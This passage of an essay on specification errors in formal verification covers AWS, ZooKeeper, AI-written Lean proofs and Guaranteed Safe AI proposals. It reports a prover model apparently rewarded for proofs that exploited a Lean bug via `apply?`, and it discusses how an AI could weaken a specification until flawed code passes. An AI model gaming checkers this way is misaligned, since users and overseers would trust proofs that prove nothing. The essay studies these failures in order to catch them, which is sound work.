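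AWS's repair arguably created a new problem. The corrected requirement used CBMC's built-in overflow test, but when AWS compiled the library for CBMC, the function used the same test. The unit proof therefore compared the test with itself, much like the leftpad specification that repeated the program, and checked none of the code that customers run.

In the case of "and" and "or", the coverage report had shown that part of the check never ran, but nobody had acted on it. Some lines go unreached for good reasons, so a coverage report has no clear pass mark. An automatic search for assertions that can never run gives a more definite warning. It would also have caught the assertion in Chapar's photo example if the tool had detected that its condition was always true.

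The paper's main text reports no new bugs in the library's code, but an appendix describes one. A function that tests whether memory contains only zeros reads that memory in a way that C leaves undefined, and could give the wrong answer. Priya and colleagues did not know whether this happened in practice. CBMC had never analysed the function, because AWS's build replaced it with a different version during verification.

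The study shows that specifications can stay wrong for years even when a capable team maintains them and they are checked again at every change to the code. The six errors among 169 unit proofs do not mean that about 4 per cent of the specifications were wrong, because several of the errors were in definitions or helper functions shared by more than one proof, AWS's later review found more errors, and Priya and colleagues say they do not know what errors remain.

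### Small reference models for S3

AWS chose not to attempt a full proof of ShardStore, a program that stores S3's data on disk. Bornholt, Joshi and colleagues (2021), in *Using Lightweight Formal Methods to Validate a Key-Value Storage Node*, considered one impractical for more than 40,000 lines of constantly changing code. Instead, they wrote reference models, which are simple programs with the same commands as the real components. For example, the real index is a complex structure spread across the disk, while its reference model is an ordinary lookup table in memory. The models have 450 lines in total.

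A test program sends the same random commands to the model and the real component and compares the results. Some commands simulate disk errors or crashes, and the model also defines which recent data the system may lose in a crash. The team runs tens of millions of these command sequences before each release. The team also checks programs that do several things at once, using model checkers that try different orders of events, exhaustively for small pieces of code and at random for large ones.

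One bug that these tests caught involved the clean-up process that recovers unused disk space. ShardStore puts a two-byte marker before each block of data and a random identifier at both ends. The bug needed this sequence:

1. ShardStore writes a block that just spills onto a second page of the disk, so that the last bytes of its closing identifier are on that page.
2. A crash destroys the second page but not the first.
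3. After restarting, ShardStore writes a new block at the start of the second page, beginning with the usual marker.
4. By chance, the marker is the same as the lost bytes of the old identifier, so the old block looks complete.
5. The clean-up process accepts the old block, skips past the start of the new one and discards it.

The developer found this bug on a local machine before submitting the change for review. The requirement that exposed it was very simple: data that ShardStore has reported as saved must still be readable after a crash. S3 keeps copies on several machines, so the bug would probably not have lost a customer's file, but it would have made crashes take more work to repair.

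The checks kept 16 issues out of the released system. Bornholt and colleagues class five as ordinary correctness problems, five as crash problems and six as concurrency problems. By their descriptions, two of the 16 were errors in the reference models. One model was not updated correctly after a crash during clean-up. Another could reuse an address that other code assumed to be unique. Comparing a model with a program can therefore lead to corrections in either, as it did at Arm.

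The first of these two errors also shows how much work automatic test simplification can save. The random test that exposed it had 61 commands, including nine crashes and 14 writes. The tool reduced this to six commands, including one crash and two single-byte writes, and a person then had to work out that the model was at fault.

The tests missed at least one bug that they should have caught. Every test used a very large cache, so the code for fetching data that was not in the cache hardly ever ran. A reviewer found a bug in that code by reading it, and the tests caught it too once the team made the cache smaller. The tests also do not cover crashes during concurrent work, or a disk that runs out of space. The team could not define correct behavior for a full disk, because a test can't easily distinguish a leak from the space that any storage system needs for its own records.

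Three specialists spent 21 person-months on the first models and tests. The ShardStore engineers, none of whom had used formal methods before, have since taken over most of the work. Bornholt and colleagues began with specialised modelling languages but switched to Rust, which ShardStore is written in, so that these engineers could keep the models up to date. The engineers also use the models in place of real components in ordinary unit tests, which gives them a practical reason to maintain the models.

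### Cedar and AWS's authorisation engine

Cedar is a language companies use to write rules about who may do what in their software, such as which employees may open a file. A mistake in Cedar could give people access they should not have, so AWS considered proofs worth the effort. *How We Built Cedar* (2024) describes a readable model of Cedar in Lean, with proofs that the model has certain security properties, and a separate production version in Rust, which has no such proofs. The team compares the outputs of the two versions on random inputs, a method called differential testing.

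Work on the proofs led to four bug fixes in Cedar's validator, which checks rules for mistakes before anyone uses them. Differential testing and tests of individual properties exposed 21 more bugs in various parts of Cedar. The proofs concerned only the model, whereas the tests also covered the Rust program, including parts that have no model, so these counts do not show that testing is the better method.

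The guarantee for customers thus depends on how thoroughly the random inputs cover the differences between the two versions. AWS describes millions of random inputs on its blog. *Your Code Has Bugs. Lean4 Has Proofs* (Pant, 2026), a talk by an AWS engineer, gives a more recent figure of about 100 million tests every night. Both figures are the company's own. A large number of tests helps only if they reach the unusual cases, as ShardStore's cache bug showed.

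AWS had an older authorisation engine that was already in use but had no formal specification. *Formally Verified Cloud Scale Authorization* explains that engineers wrote a new engine in Dafny and translated it into Java. Before deployment, they compared its behaviour with 10¹⁵ samples from the running service to make sure that the specification described what the system did. This check is unusually large and protects customers from unexpected changes, but it takes the old engine as the standard. If that engine had an unnoticed mistake, the comparison would favour a specification with the same mistake.

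### The model-code gap

A model-code gap is a difference between the design engineers verified and the program that runs. Ouyang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Grained Specifications for Distributed System Model Checking and Verification*, studied such gaps in ZooKeeper, a widely used system that helps servers coordinate. The ZooKeeper project had already adopted their TLA+ specifications as its official ones, so they were looking for weaknesses in their own work.

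When ZooKeeper's servers choose a new leader, each of the others, called followers, has to do three things:

1. It records the number of the new period of leadership.
2. It saves any changes it has received but not yet stored.
3. It sends the leader a confirmation.

In the specification, a follower records the new number, saves the changes and sends the confirmation in a single uninterruptible step. In the Java program these are separate operations, so a follower may crash after the first and restart with the new number but without the changes. The program also hands the saving to another thread, which runs at the same time, so the confirmation may go out before the changes are safely stored. Neither situation can occur in the specification, so TLC could not have examined what happens after either one.

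Ouyang and colleagues describe another type of gap, in which the specification leaves out one of the program's reactions. For example, the specification omits a follower's confirmation of a later message from the leader. As a result, TLC can miss real situations and waste time on ones the program can't reach.

There is a practical reason for these omissions. TLC could not finish checking even the simplified specification within ten days, with just three servers, three transactions and at most three crashes and three network failures. Modelling every thread would have made the problem far worse. Ouyang and colleagues therefore wrote detailed and simple versions of each part of the specification. To check a change to one part of ZooKeeper, they combine a detailed version of that part with simple versions of the rest that keep every action affecting other parts. They also run the program alongside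 the model to look for differences.

The method exposed six severe bugs in ZooKeeper, and the project has adopted the fixes. ZooKeeper is unlikely to be exceptional, since Ouyang and colleagues inspected TLA+ specifications for five other systems, including the databases MongoDB and TiDB and Microsoft's Cosmos DB, and found that they often left out concurrency within a single machine.

AWS has also tried to narrow the gap by starting from the running program. Since 2023, its tool PObserve has checked whether the P specification allows the behaviour recorded in a running system's logs. This partly answers the question that the 2015 article answered with "we do not know". PObserve checks the real program, in tests or in production, but it covers only events that happened and were logged. A failure that needs a rare 35-step sequence would go undetected until that sequence occurred.

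ShardStore, Cedar, ZooKeeper and PObserve all connect a specification to a program by comparing examples of their behaviour. None of them gives a guarantee as strong as seL4's proof, but their developers can keep changing a large system without redoing a proof. Unlike a finished proof, the comparison also keeps testing the specification against what real programs do.

### A survey of verified systems in use

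AWS's experience comes from one company with unusual resources. In *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems*, Huang, Ebersold and colleagues (2023) looked more widely for software that was both formally verified and in use. They searched the literature and also circulated a questionnaire, because many industrial projects never appear in academic papers. From 65 candidates they selected more than 30 systems, including CompCert, seL4 and HACL*, along with control software for an airport shuttle in Paris, British air traffic control and the Sizewell B nuclear power station.

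The survey is good evidence that formal verification works outside research laboratories, though the reported effort ranges from a few person-months for some small systems to 250 person-years for Sizewell B. "Verified" also means different things across the list, because some teams proved that a program does everything its specification requires, while others proved only that it is safe in particular ways.

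The survey can't show how often specifications are wrong. Its main table records tools, program sizes, effort and the properties proved, but not errors later found in the specifications. The survey also includes only systems that reached users, which leaves out failed and abandoned projects. For commercial systems they could not examine, the researchers had to rely on interviews and documents, often from the developers themselves. Huang and colleagues warn that any specification may be wrong or incomplete, and they decline to call any of the systems "bug-free".

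To estimate an error rate, someone would have to re-examine each specification in a representative sample of these systems as closely as Priya and colleagues did. They took a year to examine one library, even though its owner had published all its proofs, and many of the commercial systems in the survey are closed to outsiders.

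## Proofs and verified programs written by AI systems

In the cases so far, the programmers knew what their programs were for, and this often made up for gaps in the specification. For example, IronFleet's servers filtered out repeated requests although the specification did not require it. An AI system that writes a program or a proof searches for text that a checker will accept. It may have learned what people usually want from such a program, but the checker enforces only the formal statement.

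### A compression library written by AI agents

zlib is a widely used C library for compressing data. By April 2026, ten AI agents had written a version of it in Lean, called lean-zip, together with proofs. A June presentation by Lean (2026) describes this as the autonomous work of a general-purpose AI, and adds that the new version passed the test suite. One of the main theorems, in words, is:

*For any data smaller than 1 gigabyte and any compression level, compressing the data and then decompressing the result gives back the original.*

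kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break the library over a weekend in April. The blogger gave the code to an agent running Claude, Anthropic's AI model, after removing all theorems and documentation. An agent that knew the code was verified might have given up early. Claude ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours against six parts of the library, and wrote 48 files by hand that imitated known attacks on zlib. In 105,823,818 executions it found no memory errors in the application code. It did find two faults elsewhere.

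One bug was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved n + 24, using the extra 24 for its own records. If n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest 64-bit number, the sum doesn't fit in 64 bits and wraps around to 23. The runtime then reserved only 23 bytes but let the program read up to n bytes into them. A 156-byte ZIP archive could trigger this by listing that number as the size of its contents. The bug affected every version of Lean up to that time. Release notes from Lean (2026) record a fix on 14 April, which makes the program stop with an out-of-memory error instead.

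The other fault was in lean-zip's archive parser, which no theorems covered. The parser read the size of the contents from the archive's header and tried to allocate that much memory without comparing it with the size of the file. A tiny archive whose header gave a size of several exabytes crashed the program. The ordinary `unzip` program checks the header first.

Weissenbacher (2026) objects to describing this as finding problems in verified code, since the parser and the runtime were both unverified. He is right about the theorem, and the blog post's conclusion makes the same point. The post compares the result with CompCert, whose bugs were also outside the proved stages. Weissenbacher concedes that the crash was arguably a problem in the verified code, but counters that kirancodes.me calls it "a missing specification".

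Proving more theorems of the same kind would not have prevented the crash. Suppose the agents had also proved that extracting any archive made by lean-zip returns the original files. An attacker's archive was not made by lean-zip, so the theorem would not apply to it. The parser needed a separate requirement about hostile input.

The round-trip theorem is also weak on its own, because a "compressor" and decompressor that both return their input unchanged would satisfy it. The published lean-zip library doesn't have this problem, since other proofs cover parts of the compression format and the test suite gives further protection, but a reader couldn't tell this from the theorem alone.

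The fuzzing is better evidence about memory safety than about the theorem. In its own assessment, Claude gave much of the credit to Lean's type system, which rules out many memory errors even without a proof about compression. The tools were checking for crashes and memory errors, so they would probably have missed a file that decompressed to the wrong contents without causing either.

### Mathematical statements that differ from the problem

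AI systems also write proofs in pure mathematics, where somebody first has to translate a problem into Lean. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, audited these translations in five collections of problems that researchers use to compare AI provers. One of the faulty problems reads, in English:

*A sequence a₁, a₂, a₃, … is such that, for every positive whole number n, the terms a_d for all divisors d of n add up to 2ⁿ. Prove that n divides a_n.*

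The first four terms are 2, 2, 6 and 12, which are divisible by 1, 2, 3 and 4. Proving this for every n takes some number theory. The Lean version covers every n in Lean's natural numbers, which include 0. Every number divides 0, but Lean's library needs a finite set here, so it defines the set of divisors of 0 as empty. The sum for n = 0 is therefore 0, but 2⁰ is 1, so the assumption requires 0 = 1. No sequence satisfies this assumption, so a prover can "solve" the problem in a line or two without any number theory.

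A combinatorics problem in another collection, about an infinite word whose shortest repeating block has length N, had a similar fault. The Lean version required that the word not repeat with any period smaller than N, including 0. Every word trivially repeats with period 0, so again no word met the assumptions. The maintainers have since corrected the error.

Other mistranslations make a true statement false. One problem asks for a proof that every number of the form a² + 1 also has the form b² − 4b + 5, where a and b are positive whole numbers. This is true, because b = a + 2 gives the same number. But subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at 0, so b² − 4b counts as 0 for every b up to 4. The second formula then gives 5, 5, 5, 5, 10, 17 and so on. It never gives 2, which the first formula gives when a = 1, so the Lean statement is false and no prover can prove it.

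Unprovable statements can lower AI provers' test scores, and statements that are too weak can raise them. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 unprovable statements by hand. Two AI provers had solved none of the originals, but one solved three of the corrected versions and the other solved two. In another collection, ProofNet, many statements were weaker than the textbook exercises they came from. Provers scored lower after people repaired these statements, so part of their earlier success had come from solving easier problems.

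Automatic checks on about 10,000 statements produced 4,833 warnings, 398 of them with a machine-checked certificate that something was wrong. These numbers are not an error rate, because several of the collections are copies of one another and the same mistake may count more than once. Half of the certified findings came from a single collection whose files declared statements as axioms, so a prover could cite them instead of proving them.

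Judging whether a translation is faithful is hard even for auditors. One of the paper's main examples is a linear algebra exercise about a map T from a vector space V, which is to show that V has a subspace that T maps onto its whole range and that shares only the zero vector with the null space of T. The textbook assumes that V is finite-dimensional. The Lean version omits this assumption, which makes the statement more general but still true, because every subspace has a complement under the axiom of choice, which Lean's library accepts. The paper nonetheless calls the assumption essential.

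In the best-known case of an AI system proving the wrong statement, Aristotle, a prover built by the company Harmonic, resolved Problem 124 in a database of the mathematician Paul Erdős's open questions without human help. According to Ammanamanchi and colleagues, who cite a December 2025 account by Alexeev, the formal statement was weaker than the one Erdős intended, and nobody noticed until Aristotle found a trivial proof. Similar work on other Erdős problems exposed a missing assumption in Problem 56 and, in Problem 480, a condition that excluded zero for the wrong variable.

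The proof of Problem 124 was correct, but its shortness revealed the specification error. A short proof is suspicious when the problem is famous and open, but it is a much weaker clue when the statement is routine and everyone expects it to be easy to prove.

### Unfinished proofs that Lean appeared to accept

Provers have also benefited from faults in the proof tool. In *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025) trained a large and a small model by reinforcement learning. In each round, a model wrote 32 proofs for each of 256 problems, and each proof earned a reward of 1 if Lean verified it and 0 if not. They then tested the models on 658 problems from the Putnam, an undergraduate mathematics competition.

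The large model solved 49 problems. The small model solved fewer, but it solved 13 that the large model did not. Ren and colleagues presented this as "skill discovery". They had noticed that the small model often rewrote problems in terms of cardinals, which measure the sizes of sets, whereas the large model did not.

They printed two of these proofs, and both contain the command `apply?`. It asks Lean to search its library for a useful next step, and it's meant for people who are still working on a proof. Left in a finished proof, it has the same effect as an admitted step. One of the two problems concerns an n × n grid of 1s and −1s whose rows are mutually orthogonal. If some a × b block of the grid contains only 1s, the task is to prove that ab ≤ n. The model's proof has three main steps:

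1. It rewrites ab as the size of a set.
2. It states that this size is at most n, and gives `apply?` as the reason.
3. It turns the sizes back into ordinary numbers.

The second step is the whole problem.

Lean normally warns about an admitted step. In version 4.9.0, which Ren and colleagues used, `apply?` filled the gap without reporting an error. The use of cardinals then caused a technical error that made Lean drop the theorem and its warning before the theorem reached the kernel. Lean reported no errors, although the kernel never checked the theorem.

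*LeanTree* (2025), a paper about another proof-search system, pointed out that both printed proofs were incorrect. It suggested that the small model might have learned to exploit `apply?` while the large one had not. This explanation fits the evidence well, because the cardinals that looked like a new skill were part of the bug. But it is still a conjecture about the training, and it doesn't imply that all 13 solutions were invalid. Ammanamanchi and colleagues count at least three affected proofs, the two printed ones and one in another collection.

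*Prover Agent* (2025) reports that a second version of the DeepSeek paper corrected the results, and Lean's developers fixed the bug in version 4.20.0. The trained model still used `apply?`, however. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) describes the small model's proof of another Putnam problem, which tries two ordinary methods and falls back on `apply?` if they fail. The proof compiled and passed a scan for `sorry`, the word that marks an admitted step in Lean. The researchers discovered that a step was missing when they used Lean to list the axioms behind the proof.

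According to the Lean developers' account, quoted in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture in July 2026 that he had produced with AI assistance. The conjecture, which is still open, is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. The "disproof" had no steps assumed without proof, but it exploited an error in how the Lean kernel itself handled a complicated kind of data type. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it, and the developers released a fix within an hour.

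These bugs call for different checks. Lean has several independently written kernels, and one of them might have rejected the Collatz proof. An independent kernel would not have found a mistake in the first two DeepSeek proofs, because Lean never passed those theorems to a kernel, so someone would have had to notice that they were missing. Trust in CompCert's proofs rests partly on the argument that nobody would trigger such a bug by accident. In both cases, that argument is weaker when a system makes thousands of attempts and is rewarded in training for whatever passes.

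### Specifications for generated programs

AI systems increasingly write the specification as well as the program. In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri (2026) uses the term "intent gap" for the difference between what a user means and what a program does. He proposes a research programme to narrow this gap by automatically translating informal requests into specifications that a machine can check. The specifications may be a few example inputs and outputs, conditions that a program tests as it runs, or logical formulas that a prover checks for all inputs.

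He starts with a request to remove duplicates from a list. Given [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], a typical AI-written program returns [1, 2, 3, 4], keeping one copy of each number. But the user may have wanted [1, 3, 4], without any number that appeared twice. Lahiri gives two conditions to capture this second meaning:

- Every number in the result appears exactly once in the input.
- Every number that appears exactly once in the input is in the result.

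These conditions rule out [1, 2, 3, 4] but still allow [1, 1, 3, 4], because each number in that list appears once in the input and no number from the input is missing. A function meant to remove duplicates could therefore add some and still meet the specification. This is only an illustration, but it shows how easily a two-line specification can be too weak, even when an expert offers it as the correct one.

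Specifications written by AI can still be useful. Lahiri reports that conditions written by language models caught one bug in eight in a test on Defects4J, a collection of hundreds of real bugs from large Java projects. An older tool that infers conditions from a program's behaviour had missed some of the bugs they caught. GPT-4 did substantially better than GPT-3.5. These models are now old, and newer ones may write better specifications.

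Lahiri and colleagues measure a specification's quality by testing it before anyone writes the program. They start with inputs whose correct outputs are known. The specification should allow each correct output, which they call soundness. They then apply negative testing to results instead of programs by altering the outputs and counting how many altered outputs the specification forbids, which they call completeness.

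One of their examples is a Dafny specification, written by GPT-4, for finding the elements that two lists have in common. It required every element of the result to be in both lists, and it forbade repeats. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong". The corrected version also requires every shared element to be in the result. For the lists [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4], the two versions treat possible results as follows:

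| Result | GPT-4's specification | Corrected specification |
|---|---|---|
| [2, 3] | Allowed | Allowed |
| [2, 3, 4] | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| [2, 2, 3] | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| [2] | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Empty list | Allowed | Forbidden |
| [3, 2] | Allowed | Allowed |

The empty list always satisfied GPT-4's version. A reviewer of altered Dafny programs had found the same gap in a similar specification. Across the whole evaluation, the method exposed three specifications that the experts had mislabelled and two that were inconsistent because of copying errors.

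In the last row, both versions allow the result in reverse order, and no calculation can determine whether this is a fault. The measurement also depends on which wrong outputs the tester tries. Lahiri wants them to resemble mistakes that people and AI systems make, and considers this one of the harder parts of the problem.

A system called TiCoder generates several candidate programs, looks for inputs on which they disagree, and prompts the user to say whether a particular output is right. For a request to find the shared elements of two lists, the question might be whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. If the user says no, TiCoder discards the programs that keep repeats. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly rose from 40 to 84 per cent with TiCoder, and they found the work less demanding. The study was small and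 used benchmark problems, which are much simpler than a file server or a payment system.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues tried using language models to find mistranslated mathematics without human help. They gave GPT-5.2 a set of 92 problems, many with known errors, and asked about six types of error in each. It found 91 per cent of the errors, but only 24 per cent of the errors it reported were real. It was much better at detecting when a formula left something out than when it misrepresented the original problem. A model with this record can help people decide where to look first, but people still have to make the final judgment.

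### Cheap proofs and correct specifications

There is stronger evidence that AI reduces the human labour needed for proofs than that it makes specifications right. seL4's proof took about 20 person-years, whereas agents wrote and proved lean-zip largely on their own. Trail of Bits mentions a far larger example, Anthropic's announcement of a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines. The saving in human labour is clearly large, though none of these sources gives computing costs.

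Nobody could carefully read 13 million lines, but if the kernel is sound, people only have to read the statement. Fermat's is unusually easy to check: xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Mathematicians have agreed on its meaning for centuries. Most software has no such statement, and its users may not have decided what they want in every case.

Provers can help find specification errors. A prover can try to derive a contradiction from a theorem's assumptions, which would immediately expose the fault in the divisor problem. It can also try to prove that a specification allows an obviously wrong answer, as researchers did by hand for IronFleet. When such a check takes almost no effort, developers can run it on every specification.

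When an AI system writes both a program and its specification, some of the protection that people provided in earlier cases is lost. During seL4's verification, a failed proof meant that the code and the specification disagreed, and the team worked out which was wrong. An AI system that has to deliver a finished proof could instead weaken the specification until it matched the code, and the final version would pass every check. The same misunderstanding can also affect both the program and the specification. If a model takes "remove duplicates" to mean keeping one copy of each number, it may write a program that does this and a specification that requires it. The proof will succeed, but a user who wanted repeated numbers removed entirely will get [1, 2, 3, 4] instead of [1, 3, 4]. Showing the user that result and asking if it is right is still the quickest way to find the mistake.

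## Whether the findings carry over to AI objectives written in logic

Unlike a list of four numbers, which a user can check at a glance, a robot's behaviour over a year of deliveries can't all be checked in advance. Some researchers therefore want to state the robot's goal as a formula and prove that its behaviour satisfies it.

### What the defenders hope for

The modest version of this idea is found in reinforcement learning. Researchers there use temporal-logic formulas and also reward machines, which describe a task as a small diagram of stages. For a delivery, the machine would move from "no parcel" to "carrying" to "delivered" as the matching symbols become true, and give the reward at the last stage. Because the machine keeps track of the stage, the reward can depend on the order of events.

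*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that learn a model of their surroundings in a form that other software can analyse. Such an agent could "detect, quantify, and correct deviations from intended specifications". But it can compare its behaviour only with the written specification, which may differ from the intended one.

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, hope for much more. They want powerful AI systems to run only as programs that carry a machine-checkable proof of meeting a specification, on hardware that refuses any program without one. They divide the work into four steps:

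1. Discover the necessary knowledge and algorithms.
2. Write the specification.
3. Write a program that meets it.
4. Prove that the program meets it.

AI would do the first, third and fourth steps. People would do the second, with AI helping them notice omissions. The finished program would generally be ordinary code, because Tegmark and Omohundro think neural networks are too messy inside to verify. Other software would extract what a network had learned and rewrite it as that code.

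Tegmark and Omohundro's confidence rests on the idea that "no matter how superintelligent an AI is, it can't do what's provably impossible". This is true only within the formal model, and row-hammer showed that real chips can behave differently from the model. They anticipate this problem and ask for proofs about hardware too, but those proofs would also need a model of the physical device.

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, set out a broader family of proposals. Tegmark and Omohundro are among the co-authors. Each proposal has three components, which engineers could build to very different standards:

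| Component | Task | A weak version | A very strong version |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | Predict the effects of the AI system's actions | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | A model proved to be a sound simplification of physical laws |
| Safety specification | State which effects are acceptable | The intuitions of human judges | A complete account of what people want in every context |
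| Verifier | Establish how far the system meets the specification | Improvised tests | A proof short enough for people to read |

A guarantee in this sense may be a probability. In a simple case given by Dalrymple and colleagues, the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, so a system proved safe in the model for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Over 1,000 steps, this bound is 99.9 per cent if ε is one in a million, but only about 37 per cent if ε is one in a thousand. Somebody has to justify the value of ε, and the formula does not include the chance that the specification is wrong.

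A specification of this kind has one advantage over many rewards, which is that a system can satisfy it completely. Dalrymple and colleagues require this because it would "relieve optimisation pressure". A robot that earns a point for every parcel always gains by delivering more, whereas one that has to deliver ten parcels today gains nothing from an eleventh. This relieves the pressure only partly if the robot maximises its probability of success, because it could still take drastic measures to raise that probability from 99.9 to 99.99 per cent.

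Dalrymple and colleagues also accept that a measurable proxy for harm may track harm well in normal situations but stop doing so once a capable system optimises for the proxy. They conclude that a specification may have to be highly accurate. The defenders therefore grant that a specification written as a formula can still be wrong, but they are more hopeful than their critics about finding the error.

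### One delivery in three parts

One of Dalrymple and colleagues' examples is a household robot that brings people things without harming them. They state its specification in English. A narrower task, with invented details, shows what happens when someone tries to write the formula. The parts of the problem correspond to parts of verified software:

| Verified software | Agent with a logical objective | Delivery robot |
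|---|---|---|
| Specification | Formula | Take the parcel to the door, return to the dock and hit nobody |
| Environment assumptions | World model | How fast people move and how quickly the robot stops |
| Shim layer | Labelling function | The code that decides from camera images whether the parcel is at the door |

**The formula.** Let "loaded" mean that the robot has the parcel, "delivered" that the parcel is at the customer's door, "docked" that the robot is at its charging dock, and "hit" that it touches a person while moving. A first attempt is:

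F(loaded ∧ F(delivered ∧ F docked)) ∧ G ¬hit

The robot can satisfy the formula by carrying the parcel to the door and straight back to the dock, because the parcel only has to be at the door for a moment and the robot never has to let go of it. Letting go might jam the gripper, so training the robot to make the formula true as reliably as possible could teach it to hold on.

The designer could replace "delivered" with "G delivered", so that the parcel has to stay at the door from then on. Now the customer breaks the formula by taking the parcel inside, and the robot does better if it leaves the parcel where the customer won't find it. A third attempt uses "delivered U taken", where "taken" means that the customer has the parcel. U also requires the second event to happen eventually, so the robot fails whenever a customer is on holiday. The designer needs a weaker operator, W, which allows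 the parcel to wait forever:

F(loaded ∧ F((delivered W taken) ∧ F docked)) ∧ G ¬hit

This version still counts a theft from the doorstep as the robot's failure. Each of these mistakes is a specification error.

A robot can hit someone even when the formula is right and the proof is valid, if its world model makes a false assumption about people. Suppose the robot detects people 3 metres away and needs 1.5 seconds and half a metre to stop. Its world model assumes that nobody approaches faster than 1.5 metres per second. Someone approaching at that speed covers 2.25 metres while the robot brakes, which leaves a gap of 0.25 metres, so the verifier proves "G ¬hit". But a child running at 3 metres per second reaches the robot before it has stopped.

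The labelling function can be wrong. Suppose the robot recognises the customer's door by its number, and a glass panel nearer the dock reflects that number. When the robot leaves the parcel by the panel, the function outputs "delivered". This resembles a shim bug, because the theorem about the symbols is still true even though the customer doesn't get the parcel.

The resemblance is limited because FSCQ's shim bug lost data only if the machine crashed at the wrong moment, whereas training can steer a robot towards a labelling error. If the labelling function wrongly reports a delivery in one place in 1,000, a robot that visits only customers' doors may rarely meet the error. A robot that practises in 5,000 random places will meet it about five times, and if one of those places offers an easier way to satisfy the formula, training will reinforce going there.

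The labelling function also helps determine what the formula means. Chapar's specification described what clients should read, so users could see that the servers had broken it. A robot by the glass panel, however, satisfies every symbol it has. Dalrymple and colleagues allow specifications in which neural networks decide whether terms such as "person" apply, which makes the labelling function part of the specification.

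### How well people read formulas

Small differences between formulas like these are easy to miss. Without a G in front, "near → X stopped" applies only to the first step, so the robot need not stop for anyone who is near later, although the formula looks as if it requires the robot to stop whenever someone is near. "Delivered U taken" requires the customer to collect the parcel, which someone reading it as ordinary English could easily miss.

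Experiments suggest that such mistakes are a serious problem. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman et al., 2022) studied misconceptions about linear temporal logic, the language of the formulas above, and found that people often make mistakes when translating English into it. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) instead gave people temporal-logic specifications and asked them to judge whether a system that obeyed the specifications would be safe and achieve its goal. To the researchers' knowledge, it was the first study of this question and the first to include people with no training in formal methods.

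A study of how well people understand temporal-logic specifications concluded that they are not inherently interpretable to humans, and that the experts among its participants were overconfident in their understanding. This overconfidence matters more for safety than the mistakes do. A reviewer who finds a formula confusing can ask for a simulation or a second opinion, but one who wrongly feels sure will approve it.

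These findings weaken a common argument for logical objectives, that people can inspect a formula but not a neural network. A formula gives reviewers something definite to discuss, but they need a tool to work out exactly which behaviours it allows. Siu, Leahy and Mann leave open the possibility that better-designed notations or displays could help. Both studies concern people reading or writing formulas, so they don't show how often deployed agents have had wrong ones.

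### The dispute over world models

Critics have concentrated on the world model. Nora Ammann, a co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, replied to them in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, where she named an essay by Andrew Dickson and a talk by Zac Hatfield-Dodds as the most substantive criticisms.

Dickson doubts that anyone can model the relevant parts of the world, or measure their starting state, well enough to support strong proofs. Ammann answers that a model can be accurate without being exact. It can set a limit of 50 degrees on a temperature without predicting its value, and a proof that needs only this limit still holds. Formal-methods researchers call such a model a sound overapproximation, because it allows everything that can happen and usually more.

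For the delivery robot, the designer could assume only that nobody moves faster than 10 metres per second, which covers the running child and nearly everyone else. But a person at that speed travels 3 metres in 0.3 seconds, so the robot would have to stop in less time than that. It might need to move very slowly or carry much better sensors. A still more cautious model could make the proof impossible for any useful robot. One critic, who had attended the workshop where the original paper took shape, replied under Ammann's post that it was "risible" to claim that useful overapproximations were feasible. That is too sweeping, since engineers already prove limits on the behaviour of aircraft controllers, but neither side has shown where overapproximations stop being useful.

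The biggest disagreement is over biology. Tegmark and Omohundro imagine DNA synthesis machines that work only with a proof of safety. According to Ammann, Dickson argues that predicting whether a virus is dangerous would require simulating the whole human body molecule by molecule. Hatfield-Dodds, in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, says that proposals of this kind require "like a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

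Ammann replies that the question can be much narrower. To show that a virus can't infect people, it would be enough to check each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells and show that no pair lets the virus in. This standard would forbid some useful gene therapies. She accepts that the full plan is too hard for current technology.

Her reply makes the model easier by changing the specification. "No viral protein opens a human cell" does not cover a gene for a bacterial toxin, which could be dangerous without any virus. The 2024 proposal had asked the machine to refuse sequences useful for making toxic substances as well as pathogens. In a comment on Ammann's post, Omohundro assumes that a biosafety board has drawn up a list of permitted sequences, and that the proof covers only whether the machine can be made to produce anything else. This theorem is far more realistic,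 but the board now has to make the difficult judgment about which sequences are safe, and if it lists a dangerous one by mistake, the proof would not stop the machine from producing it.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply more generally that any approach to AI safety relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is right, and seL4's published assumptions show how useful an explicit list can be. They also argue that if AI systems can plan reliably enough to be dangerous, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This argument is weaker, because a safety proof has to cover every plan the system might choose, while an attacker only needs to predict the results of one plan that works.

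A world model can also become wrong after deployment. Researchers at the University of York argue that an autonomous system must keep checking whether its assumptions still hold, for instance when visibility gets worse or a sensor becomes less reliable. Ammann describes one design that makes such checks easier to use:

1. A capable but untrusted AI system proposes the next action.
2. A checker works out whether a simple backup controller could still bring the system to safety afterwards.
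3. If it could, the action goes ahead. If not, the backup takes over.

The checker has to look only a step or two ahead, and the specification needs to describe only the states from which the backup can recover. The delivery robot's backup would be its brakes, but they still couldn't save the child, because by the time the robot measures the child's speed, it is too late to brake. So the checker needs its own correct assumption about how fast people may approach.

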